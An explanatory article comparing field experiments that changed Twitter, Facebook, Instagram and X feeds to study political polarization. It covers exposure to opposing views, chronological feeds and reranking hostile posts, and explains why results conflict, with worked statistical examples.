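# Field experiments that change social media feeds to reduce political polarization, and why their results conflict

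## What a feed experiment changes and how polarization is measured

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a platform shows users when they open it. On most large platforms, a program called a ranking algorithm chooses and orders those posts. Critics have long suspected that these algorithms make people more hostile to their political opponents. Since 2018, researchers have tested this with field experiments, in which they change the real feeds of consenting users on Twitter (X since 2023), Facebook, Instagram, Reddit or Bluesky, leave other users' feeds unchanged, and survey both groups about politics. Most of this work concerns Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Some of the experiments reduced hostility a little, several detected no change, and one moved opinions toward greater polarization. The results may conflict partly because the experiments changed different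 things in the feed and measured polarization in different ways.

### How a platform builds a feed

A ranked feed starts from far more posts than anyone could read. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a fast, rough first step cuts them to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, which includes clicking, liking, commenting, resharing, and spending time on it. The model bases its predictions mostly on how people with similar histories reacted to similar posts. The platform turns the predictions into a score, sorts the posts by it, and makes some adjustments, for instance so that one prolific friend does not fill the screen.

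X published the code for its main feed, "For You", in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the version that X (2026) released in May, candidates come from two pools: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a similarity search finds across the whole platform. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A model then estimates the probability of fifteen different actions, and the score is a weighted sum:

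score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, replies and reposts raise a post's score, while blocking, muting and reporting lower it. As an invented example, suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A holiday photo with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. A political jibe with a 2% chance of each scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, so it ranks higher. Angry and approving replies count the same. The order matters because people rarely reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

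A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without using the prediction. It usually includes posts those accounts reshared, so what the user sees still depends partly on other people's taste.

### Where a researcher can step in

The simplest intervention changes whom the user follows and leaves the algorithm alone. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, offered Twitter users $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media outlets and other prominent figures on the opposing political side.

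A researcher can also change which posts can appear in the feed, for example by removing reshared posts, or keep the same posts and change their order, which is called reranking. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to move everything from like-minded sources lower in the feed. Like-minded sources are friends, pages and groups whose estimated political leaning matches the user's.

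Researchers can rerank a feed without the platform's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that intercepts a user's X feed before it appears and sends it to a server. There a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, scores the political posts, and the server returns the feed in a new order. This adds about three seconds when the feed first opens.

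Finally, a researcher can add posts from outside the feed. One of the feeds tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) added news posts, which made up to 15% of what the user saw.

Browser extensions have limits that a platform's own engineers do not face. Stray and colleagues' extension received only the top 30 to 50 items each platform had already picked, and it could not change feeds in phone apps, where most people use social media. Under any method, moving some posts down also moves others up. When Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources, politically neutral sources filled more of the space than opposing ones did.

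### Three accounts of how a feed could polarize

One account holds that people meet too few political opponents online. In echo chambers where nobody contradicts them, they come to see the other side as a caricature. If this is right, polarization should fall when users see more from cross-cutting sources (friends, pages or groups of the opposing leaning) or less from like-minded ones. A large literature on contact between rival groups supports this idea. But as Bail and colleagues point out, that research studied people who interacted in person, and reading a reposted message from a senator involves much less contact.

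Political psychology also predicts the opposite. People who read something that conflicts with their views often argue against it in their heads and end up more committed than before, which researchers call a backfire or boomerang effect. Bail and colleagues preregistered both predictions (recorded them before seeing the data), along with a third, that conservatives would backfire more than liberals. Later evidence has not settled whether exposure to opposing views increases or reduces polarization. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* lists one experiment in which opposing views on Twitter increased polarization and another in which opposing news on Facebook reduced it. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports few boomerang effects even from strongly slanted material.

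A second explanation is that the algorithm selects posts by predicted engagement. Piccardi and colleagues describe a suspected loop in which a user likes posts that fit their politics, the algorithm treats each like as a request for more, and the feed leans further in that direction. If so, a chronological feed should help. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that prediction for the experiment that tested such a feed on Facebook and Instagram. There is also some evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them.

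The remaining explanation is that contempt for the other party may polarize people, whoever posts it and whatever rule ranks it. If so, people should feel warmer toward opponents when hostile posts are removed from their feeds and colder when they are added. Piccardi and colleagues argue that earlier experiments, which changed sources or the ranking rule, altered this content only diffusely, which made mixed results likely. Sorting posts by hostility while a user scrolls was hardly practical before language models. Stray and colleagues also rank bridging content higher, meaning posts that people on both political sides are likely to value.

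These accounts overlap. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which moralizing, toxic or hostile posts drew more engagement, which would explain how an engagement-ranked feed becomes hostile. Piccardi and colleagues' data from X fit this explanation less well, because although political posts drew more engagement than other posts, hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

The accounts can also recommend opposite changes to a feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan material but may have strengthened echo chambers. That is progress for people worried about hostile content, but not for those worried about too little contact with the other side.

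### Warmth toward parties and distance on issues

Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party (the in-party) than toward the other (the out-party). Issue polarization is how far apart partisans stand on policy questions. A person can come to dislike the other party without changing their mind about taxes. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro note in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* that the two may have different causes and consequences.

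Bail and colleagues measured policy opinions by having participants rate their agreement with ten statements on a seven-point scale, then combining the ratings into a score from liberal to conservative. Piccardi and colleagues used a feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100 degrees.

Take a person who rates the in-party 80 and the out-party 25, a gap of 55. That is close to the American average. Boxell and colleagues put the gap at 56.3 in 2020, and Levine, in *Affective polarization is symmetrical*, puts each side's rating of the other in the mid-twenties. Small changes in the two ratings affect the two possible outcomes differently:

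| What happens | In-party | Out-party | Change in out-party warmth | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer toward opponents only | 80 | 27 | +2 | −2 |
| Warmer toward everyone | 82 | 27 | +2 | 0 |
| Cooler toward own party only | 78 | 25 | 0 | −2 |

A study can measure polarization by how warmly people feel toward the other party, or by the gap between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other. If someone warms equally to both parties, the first measure shows less polarization but the gap doesn't change. The gap can also shrink because someone likes their own party less, even if they like the other party no better than before.

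Two of the main results use different measures. Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile posts on X and found that warmth toward the other party rose by 2.11 degrees. Stray and colleagues found that the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees, as participants became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues present the two figures as similar, which is fair only if participants' warmth toward their own party stayed roughly the same in the X experiment.

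### What the statistics can detect

Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, whose feeds change, or a control group, whose feeds do not. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the feed change if it is too large to be due to chance.

Some people assigned to a treatment don't take it. Only 57.2% of the Republicans whom Bail and colleagues invited to follow the automated account agreed to do so. Comparing just those people with the control group would undo the randomization, because people willing to read opposing views may already differ from those who aren't. Researchers therefore usually estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. For these Republicans, it was a shift of 0.12 points toward conservatism on the seven-point scale.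 The estimate for those who followed the account throughout was 0.19, which is larger because it doesn't average in people who never saw the posts.

To compare surveys with different scales, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a sample. If thermometer gaps have an SD of 25 degrees, a 2-degree effect is 0.08 SD.

Suppose an experiment has 1,000 people in each group, the same SD of 25, and a gap 2 degrees smaller in the treatment group. The standard error, which is how far chance alone would typically move the measured difference from its true value, is 25 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 1.1 degrees. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, extends about two standard errors each way, from a 0.2-degree increase in the gap to a 4.2-degree reduction. Because this range includes zero, the experiment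 has a null result, meaning its estimate cannot be statistically distinguished from zero. That doesn't prove the feed has no effect, since the data also fit a reduction of 4 degrees.

Before running an experiment, researchers can calculate its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that would produce a statistically significant estimate with a chosen probability, typically 80%. This definition comes from *Power calculations*, a guide by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. A shortcut in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* amounts to multiplying the standard error by 2.8, which gives 3.1 degrees in the example. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many people. J-PAL also calculates that a study needs four times the sample to detect the same effect if only half the treatment group receives the treatment.

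A study can detect much smaller effects if it asks participants the same questions beforehand, because the only variation that then adds noise is the part that earlier answers don't predict. Nyhan and colleagues had 23,377 participants and report a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD for affective polarization. The shortcut calculation, which ignores earlier answers, would give about 0.037 SD.

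In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had 727 participants and a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. By the same shortcut, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about 2.8 degrees, somewhat more than the 2.11 they found. Their result is statistically significant, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Two yardsticks from the American trend

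Researchers usually judge whether 2 degrees is a lot by comparing it with the long rise of polarization in the United States. Boxell and colleagues calculate that the average gap grew from 27.4 degrees in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. That increase of 28.9 degrees equals 1.08 of the 1978 standard deviation (26.7 degrees) and is the source of the often-cited "1.1 SD over 40 years".

The gap between Americans' warmth toward their own party and toward the other party grew by 0.56 degrees a year, based on a straight line fitted to all seventeen surveys in Boxell and colleagues' American series. Stray and colleagues round this to 0.6. Warmth toward the other party fell by 0.62 degrees a year, which accounts for the whole trend, so 0.6 degrees a year can serve as a benchmark for either measure. The benchmark is approximate, because dividing the gap's total growth of 28.9 degrees by 42 years gives 0.69,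 close to the rate implied when Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.11 degrees with three years of polarization. Boxell and colleagues call the straight line only a convenient summary, and their figures leave out people who name a party only when pressed.

Comparing effects in standard deviations (SD) takes more care, because experiments use the SD of their own samples, and sometimes of a broader index. Stray and colleagues report a fall of 0.027 SD in an index that combines the thermometer with a question about friendship across party lines. Their 1.5-degree fall in the thermometer gap alone would be 0.056 SD if divided by the 1978 SD, about twice as much.

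How large an effect seems also depends on what it is compared with. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham puts the effects of three Facebook experiments from 2020 below 0.03 SD, which seems negligible because it is less than 3% of the 40-year rise in polarization. But in 1978 units, 0.03 SD is 0.8 degrees, or more than a year of the national trend, which seems substantial for a change to one website. Neither comparison shows how much of the rise social media caused, and Cunningham argues that effects this small on individual users are compatible with a large effect on the country.

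## 2018–2021: Showing people posts from the other side

Two early field experiments tested the echo-chamber account by putting posts from the opposing side into people's feeds. On Twitter, Bail and colleagues found that Republicans who received liberal posts became more conservative. Levy's *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021) reports a Facebook experiment in which news from the other side made people slightly less hostile to the opposing party but did not change their opinions.

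### A month of opposing politicians on Twitter

A survey firm recruited Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week, and 1,652 of them answered a first survey in mid-October 2017. Bail and colleagues waited a week before offering a random share of them $11 to follow an automated account. The delay made it harder for participants to connect the offer with the political questions they had just answered. Participants did not know in advance what the account would repost. Republicans were offered a liberal account and Democrats a conservative one, and both accounts reposted randomly chosen messages from a list of 4,176 political sources.

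People can follow an account without reading it, so the researchers paid participants up to $18 more for weekly quizzes about its posts. Twice a day the account also posted a picture of an animal, which the researchers deleted just before each quiz so nobody could look up the answer. About 62% of followers answered all of a week's questions about the messages correctly, and half identified the animal. As Levy points out, Bail and colleagues also asked participants to switch off Twitter's ranking algorithm so it would not push the reposted messages down the feed.

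The outcome was each person's score on the ten-statement scale of policy opinions. Five statements should appeal to liberals and five to conservatives, according to the study's appendix, which the news site Inverse quotes. A habit of agreeing with every statement therefore does not push a person's score to either side.

The final analysis covered 697 Democrats and 542 Republicans. In the table, positive numbers mean a shift toward conservatism on the seven-point scale. The bracketed 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published estimates and their t-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error).

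| Whom the estimate describes | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Followed the account all month | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.06) |
| Answered some quiz questions | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.53) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.08) |
| Answered all quiz questions | 0.60 (0.14 to 1.06) | −0.14 (−0.51 to 0.23) |

Only the Republican shift is statistically significant. If the score is a plain average of the ten ratings, a shift of 0.12 points (0.11 SD) is about the same as one person moving one step on one statement.

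The estimates grow from row to row, and Bail and colleagues note that the effect increases with compliance. The pattern is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the method attributes the whole difference between invited and uninvited people to those who complied. A stricter definition of compliance leaves fewer people to account for the same difference, so the estimate per person rises. Of the Republicans invited, 38% answered some of the quiz questions, and dividing the overall difference of 0.12 by 0.38 gives about 0.31, the published figure. The estimate in the bottom row is also valid only if the liberal account had no effect on anyone who missed a question. The more reliable figure is 0.12, which Bail and colleagues call their most cautious estimate.

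The evidence that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently is also fairly weak. Democrats moved 0.02 points away from the messages they received and Republicans moved 0.12. The difference of 0.10 points has a standard error of about 0.05, so its statistical significance is borderline. The data are consistent with a backfire only among Republicans, as the researchers' third hypothesis predicted, but also with a smaller backfire in both parties.

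Bail and colleagues could not say why Republicans' views shifted. After additional analyses, they were confident that participants were not just reacting to being studied, and that the liberal account's messages were not more extreme than the conservative account's. They could not rule out that any extra politics in the feed would have had the same effect, or that Republicans were responding to seeing more women and members of racial and ethnic minorities. They also suspected that the sources mattered, because politicians and other prominent partisans are more polarized than ordinary voters, and some participants may resent elites of any kind.

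At the time, Bail and colleagues concluded that introducing people to a broad range of opposing views on a site like Twitter might be counterproductive, particularly if liberals initiated it. Bail told the public radio station CAI that polarization had not fallen in either party. Nieman Lab reported the result under the headline *Republicans who follow liberal Twitter bots actually become more conservative* (2018), but warned that the payments might have skewed it and that a bot is not a person. Bail and colleagues also cautioned against concluding that opposing views increase polarization in all settings.

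### Free news subscriptions on Facebook

Levy recruited American adults through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018, and 37,494 of them completed a first survey. At the end of the survey, Levy offered a random third of them subscriptions to four liberal news outlets, another third subscriptions to four conservative ones, and the control group nothing. The main liberal outlets were HuffPost, MSNBC, *The New York Times* and *Slate*, and the main conservative ones were Fox News, *National Review*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Times*. Levy offered a substitute to anyone who already subscribed to one of these.

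Participants subscribed with one click on Facebook's usual "Like Page" button. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw, and they could ignore the posts or unsubscribe. Although participants received no reward for subscribing, 48% of those offered outlets from the opposing side subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets that matched their own politics.

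A browser extension recorded what some of the participants saw and read on their computers. Over two weeks, offering participants opposing outlets added 31 posts from those outlets to each person's feed. People in the control group saw about three such posts. The added posts were still a small part of the feed, since the control group saw 2,335 posts of all kinds. Visits to the opposing outlets' websites rose by 79%, from 1.7 to about 3.0 per person. The true numbers are probably higher, because the extension could not record phone use.

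People mostly did not offset the new outlets by reading less from others with the same slant. In the two weeks after the offers, the group offered conservative outlets visited news sites that were further to the right than those the group offered liberal outlets visited. The difference was 14% of the usual distance between conservatives and liberals. It shrank over the following weeks but was still detectable after twelve. Levy concluded that people read much of their news simply because it turns up in front of them.

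About two months after the offers, 17,635 participants answered a final survey. Levy measured affective polarization with an index of five questions. One was the feeling thermometer, and the others asked participants how hard they found it to see things from each party's point of view, how important it was to consider that point of view, how many good ideas each party had, and how upset they would be if their child married someone from the opposing party.

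Participants offered opposing outlets scored 0.033 SD lower on this index than those offered matching outlets, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.06. For people who subscribed, Levy estimates a reduction of 0.06 SD. On the thermometer alone, the gap between ratings of the two parties shrank by 0.58 degrees among everyone offered opposing outlets and by 0.96 degrees among subscribers, but this result is significant only at the 10% level. Levy puts the national rise in this gap between 1996 and 2016 at 3.83 to 10.52 degrees, depending on which survey respondents are counted, so 0.58 degrees equals between one and three years of the rise. The largest change was in how hard people found it to see things from the other party's point of view.

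These figures compare people offered opposing news with people offered like-minded news, not with the control group, whose feeds did not change. Relative to the control group, offering opposing outlets lowered the index by 0.028 SD, while offering like-minded outlets hardly changed it. This suggests that most of the difference came from the opposing news. But 49% of the control group finished the final survey, compared with 46% of people who got an offer. Under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out, the effect of offering opposing outlets could be zero. The comparison between the two offers is more reliable because equal shares of both groups dropped out, though more than half of all participants had left by the final survey.

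The experiment changed people's feelings but had no detectable effect on their political opinions. Levy measured opinions by combining answers to twenty questions about the politics of early 2018, such as the new tariffs, gun control and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. People offered conservative outlets ended up 0.005 SD to the right of people offered liberal ones, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out an effect larger than 0.8% of the distance between liberals and conservatives. Because an average of zero could hide persuasion in some people and backlash in others, Levy also estimated the effects separately for liberals and conservatives, and found no sign of backlash in either.

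Participants felt better about the opposing party without moving toward its views. Levy's preferred explanation is that they came to understand the party's reasons but did not find them important enough to change their minds. The data are consistent with this, but the experiment did not test it directly. Participants learned few new facts about current events and did not revise their estimates of how extreme the opposing party was, so neither seems to explain why their feelings changed. The change was in attitudes toward the opposing party, which counts against the idea that critical coverage made participants like their own party less.

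### How Facebook's algorithm limited opposing news

The offer of matching outlets added 64 posts to a participant's feed in two weeks, about twice as many as the offer of opposing outlets. To find out why, Levy broke exposure into three factors:

posts seen from an outlet = subscribed (1 or 0) × the outlet's share of the feed once subscribed × total posts seen

The algorithm affects how many of an outlet's posts a subscriber sees by setting the outlet's share of the feed. As an invented example, suppose two people each scroll through 2,000 posts. One subscribes to an outlet that matches their politics, and the other subscribes to an opposing outlet. If the algorithm gives the matching outlet 2% of the feed and the opposing outlet 1.2%, the first person sees 40 posts from their outlet and the second sees 24, although they were equally willing to subscribe.

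Because the offers were random, Levy could estimate what share of the feed each kind of new subscription filled. A subscription to an opposing outlet filled a smaller share, and this accounted for about 40% of the gap in posts seen, more than any other factor. People also subscribed to fewer opposing outlets, and those offered them seem to have used Facebook a little less, though the drop is only marginally significant. If the drop is real, a company that wants to keep people scrolling has a reason to show them less news from the other side.

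Facebook's algorithm could have produced this finding without sorting posts by politics, because its predictions draw on past behavior, which correlates with political leaning. Levy's estimate of the algorithm's effect therefore includes the influence of users' own habits. The estimate grew slightly from the first week to the second, as one would expect if the algorithm was learning from their clicks. Advertising could also have contributed, since outlets can pay to reach sympathetic readers, but excluding suspected ads changed the breakdown little.

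In Levy's control group, however, the news in people's feeds was no more one-sided than the set of outlets they had chosen to follow. Levy suggests that people who subscribe to an opposing outlet without being prompted are unusually interested in it, so the algorithm filters out fewer of that outlet's posts. If so, a more balanced algorithm would change little for the many users who follow only outlets on their own side.

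Levy argued that social media algorithms may increase polarization by limiting exposure to opposing news. He estimated that the thermometer gap would be 3.94 degrees smaller if people's Facebook feeds contained equal amounts of opposing and matching news. In a more realistic scenario, where feeds contained the same mix of news as people's browsing elsewhere, the gap would be only 0.24 to 0.62 degrees smaller. Both calculations depend on a marginally significant estimate from the small group with the browser extension, and neither accounts for the possibility that users would leave Facebook if it changed that much.

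Levy concluded, more hopefully, that simply suggesting people subscribe to news outlets can diversify their news and reduce hostility. Stray and colleagues later tried a related approach, in which the ranking software itself inserted the news.

### Why the two results differ

| | Bail and colleagues | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and length | Twitter, one month | Facebook, about two months |
| Opposing posts came from | Mostly politicians and other prominent partisans | News outlets |
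| Why people kept seeing them | Payments and weekly quizzes | Their own choice and Facebook's algorithm |
| Compared with | People with no invitation | People offered like-minded news |
| Policy opinions | Republicans moved right, no clear change in Democrats | No detectable change |
| Feelings toward parties | Not the study's outcome | Slightly less polarized |

The two experiments' main results concern different kinds of polarization, so both could be true of the same person. After a month of liberal posts, a Republican might become firmer on taxes and less hostile to Democrats. But Levy also measured opinions, and on those the experiments disagree. Republicans in the Twitter experiment moved 0.11 SD away from the views they read, while Levy found no such movement among conservatives, with more than ten times as many participants in the analysis. This may be partly because Levy asked mostly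 about people and events in the news, while Bail and colleagues asked about broader policy questions.

Differences between the samples are a less likely explanation. Levy's sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, which might have hidden a backfire among Republicans only. But the effect on hostility was similar for liberals and conservatives, and it stayed about the same when Levy reweighted the sample to resemble the country's population.

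Levy gives two explanations. One is that people get more upset at opposing politicians and commentators than at opposing news outlets. The other is that different kinds of people ended up reading the posts in the two experiments. A conservative who can't stand MSNBC would decline Levy's offer or unsubscribe after a few days, but might follow a liberal Twitter account for $11 and keep reading it for the quiz money. On this view, the backfire is real but happens mainly in people who would never choose to see such posts. A platform that pushed opposing posts at everyone would therefore be closer to the Twitter experiment, while one that only suggested new subscriptions would be closer to the Facebook one.

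The amount of material also differed, with the Twitter accounts posting 24 messages a day and Levy's offer adding about two posts a day to the feeds he could observe. Neither experiment varied the source, the payment and the amount separately, so their results can't show which of these mattered.

### Later tests of backfire

The evidence for backfire was shaky even before the Twitter experiment. Much of it came from studies in which researchers corrected a false belief, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Bail and colleagues acknowledged that two recent attempts to replicate such findings had failed.

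Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for backlash in three large survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. They found none, even under conditions that should favor it in theory. Instead, people's views moved in the direction of the information they read. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020), British Journal of Political Science 50(4)* makes eight small corrections that don't change this result. The experiments are good evidence against a general tendency to backfire, but weaker evidence against the Twitter result, because reading something once in a survey is quite unlike seeing a month of messages from the other party's politicians.

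A television experiment tested longer exposure. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on fake news, summarizes Broockman and Kalla's experiment with 763 Fox News viewers, which replaced watching Fox with watching CNN during the 2020 presidential campaign. The change lowered viewers' warmth toward Donald Trump by 2.9 degrees and made them more doubtful, by 0.20 SD, that Fox would report it if Trump did something wrong. Both shifts were in CNN's direction, the opposite of a backfire. Because CNN is a news outlet, this experiment resembles Levy's more than the Twitter one.

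Other work suggests that backfire depends on the speaker and the tone. *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) describes a survey experiment in which opposing views from experts pushed people further apart on an issue, while opposing views from celebrities made no difference. That fits Bail and colleagues' suspicion about elites, although experts are not politicians. When researchers had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions, attitudes hardened only if the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Political messages on Twitter are often both, which might explain why a backfire appeared there and not with ordinary news posts, but nobody has shown that tone caused the 2017 backfire.

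In a 2020 experiment, Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources in Facebook users' feeds. Users saw more from sources on the other political side, but their attitudes did not measurably change for better or worse.

Researchers still treat the question as open. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the same increase in contact with opponents brings the two sides together if people tend to move toward views they encounter, but drives them apart if people tend to recoil from opposing views. The model reproduces the direction of the Twitter result when recoil dominates, but it cannot explain why Republicans would react more strongly than Democrats because it treats both sides identically.

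## The 2020 election on Facebook and Instagram: chronological feeds and feeds without reshares

Bail's team and Levy could add posts to people's feeds but could not change the algorithm that ranked them. During the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds themselves for tens of thousands of consenting users and studied the results with outside academics. Some users got a chronological feed, others a feed without reshared posts, and others a feed without political ads. The researchers detected no effect of any of these changes on polarization.

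### Who controlled the research

The partnership began in the spring of 2020. Two professors, Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, chose 15 other academics to join them, and Meta had no veto over their choices. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes how the academics and Meta divided the work.

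The academics proposed studies within an agreed scope, the influence of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election. They chose to study misinformation and political knowledge, polarization, political participation, and attitudes toward democratic norms and institutions. Meta's researchers advised on feasibility. The company could reject a study only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news release from Princeton SPIA, where one of the lead authors works.

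For each paper, a few of the academics had the final say over the preregistered plan, the analysis and the text. Meta could not block a paper because of its findings. It could review drafts, but could ask only for changes that protected confidential or personal information.

Meta's staff, however, handled the raw data. They wrote the code that turned platform records into tables and ran most of the initial analyses. The academics checked the code, inspected anonymized samples through screen sharing and reran analyses themselves where privacy rules allowed. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* reports that the academics turned down temporary jobs at Meta, which would have let them see the raw data, because they wanted to stay independent.

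Meta paid for recruitment, data collection and participants' fees. The academics took no money from the company for this project, though several disclose research funding from Meta on the web page for *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was an outside observer with access to the project. Tech Policy Press quotes his judgment that the studies are rigorous but that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Critics later raised both this point and the emergency measures Meta applied to ordinary feeds around the election.

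Meta regards the number of minutes people spend on its platforms as sensitive business information, so the papers report time spent only relative to the average user's.

### Recruitment, surveys and timing

Between August 31 and September 12, 2020, Meta showed 14.6 million American adults on Facebook an invitation at the top of their feeds. About 988,000 clicked on it, 193,880 agreed to take part, and 75,276 finished the baseline survey, or one in 195 people invited. On Instagram, 4.6 million people saw the invitation and 47,659 finished the survey, about one in 97.

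In the consent form, the researchers promised participants at least $30 and warned them that they might see more or less of certain topics, ads or friends, but did not say which change they would get. The researchers then randomly assigned the Facebook participants to one of seven treatments or to a control group of about 20,000, whose feeds stayed the same.

Several of the experiments share this control group, and their papers report the same figures for it. If the control group happened to be slightly more or less polarized than the treatment groups, every comparison with it would be off in the same direction. The null results are therefore not fully independent.

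Participants answered five surveys. Nyhan and colleagues, who ran the project's experiment on like-minded sources, give the schedule:

| Dates in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 31 – September 12 | Survey 1 |
| September 8 – 23 | Survey 2 |
| September 24 | Feeds change |
| October 9 – 23 | Survey 3 |
| November 3 | Election day |
| November 4 – 18 | Survey 4 |
| December 9 – 23 | Survey 5 |
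| December 23 | Feeds return to normal |

Nyhan and colleagues measured attitudes using the two surveys after the election, while people's feeds were still altered, so the results don't show how long any change lasts.

People who accept such an invitation differ from the typical user. The Facebook control group spent 73% more time on the site each day than the average American who uses it at least once a month. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, 57% of participants were women, 51% had a college degree and 54% leaned Democratic. The researchers corrected for this with survey weights, which count people from underrepresented groups more heavily so that the results describe Facebook users in general. Weighting makes the estimates less precise, because a few people's answers then have a large effect on the result.

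The researchers also preregistered a rule for stopping any treatment that seemed to do harm. They would have stopped a treatment if it lowered participants' intention to vote by significantly more than five percentage points, or raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by significantly more than ten. When they checked on October 26, the effects of every treatment were far below these limits.

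### Sorting posts by time

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared the normal ranked feeds with chronological ones. The two groups together included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The researchers predicted that chronological feeds would reduce polarization, knowledge of the campaign and participation in politics.

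People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms, and they liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of that time on competing platforms instead. Tech Policy Press reports that time on TikTok rose by 36% (about 2.2 hours over the whole study) and time on YouTube by 20% (about 5.6 hours).

The same primer says time on Facebook and Instagram fell by 73%, which is almost certainly a mistake. In its entry on the reshares experiment, 73% is how much more the control group used the platform than the average user did. The two figures are easy to confuse when a company doesn't release the number of minutes people spent. Suppose the average user spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook and the control group, at 73% more, spends about 52. If a chronological feed reduced that to 42 minutes, use would have fallen by about a fifth and would still be 40% above average.

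The content also changed. As a share of the Facebook feed, uncivil posts fell by almost half, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and political posts rose by about 15%. Political and untrustworthy content also rose on Instagram, but Guess and colleagues report a decline in uncivil content only for Facebook.

These percentages can make small numbers of posts sound large. Nyhan and colleagues report that people in the control group saw 267 posts on a typical day and that Facebook's software classed 3.15% of them as uncivil. That is about eight uncivil posts a day, so cutting their share by almost half would remove about four.

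Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds did not significantly change affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or turnout on either platform. The results did not support their prediction that these feeds would reduce polarization, or their predictions about knowledge and turnout.

A small effect is still possible. The political-ads experiment can be used to estimate what size of effect would have gone undetected, because it drew on the same pool of participants and also weighted its results. With about 21,000 survey responses on Facebook, its 95% confidence interval for affective polarization extended about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate. The chronological experiment was of similar size, so its precision was probably similar. It could easily have missed a change of 0.02 SD, about one year of the American trend. But it would probably have detected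 a change of 2.11 degrees, which Piccardi and colleagues later found on X and which is about 0.08 SD in 1978 units.

Guess and colleagues suggest that three months may be too short for a new feed to change attitudes. They also note that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced which posts those friends found and reshared. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds cannot remove that influence, so its result may differ from the effect of changing everyone's feed. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a commentary from a co-author's research center, finds the null result unsurprising because Facebook is only a fraction of what people read and hear, and because people's party loyalties are tied to their identities.

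### Why a chronological feed is a mixed treatment

Switching to a chronological feed changes several things at once, so it is not a clean test of whether algorithms polarize people. Sorting by time removes all the effects of the ranking, including any demotion of dubious sources, and favors accounts that post often. These changes may not all push attitudes in the same direction.

If contempt for the other party polarizes people, a feed with half as many uncivil posts should reduce polarization. More political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources might increase it. An average effect near zero could mean that none of these changes matters, or that their effects offset each other. For example, less incivility might reduce polarization by 0.03 SD while more political content increases it by 0.02 SD, leaving a net change far too small to detect.

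The drop in time spent also makes the results harder to interpret, because the content figures are shares of the feed and a person who scrolls less sees fewer posts of every kind. A feed that is 13% shorter, with a political share that is 15% larger, contains about the same number of political posts as before.

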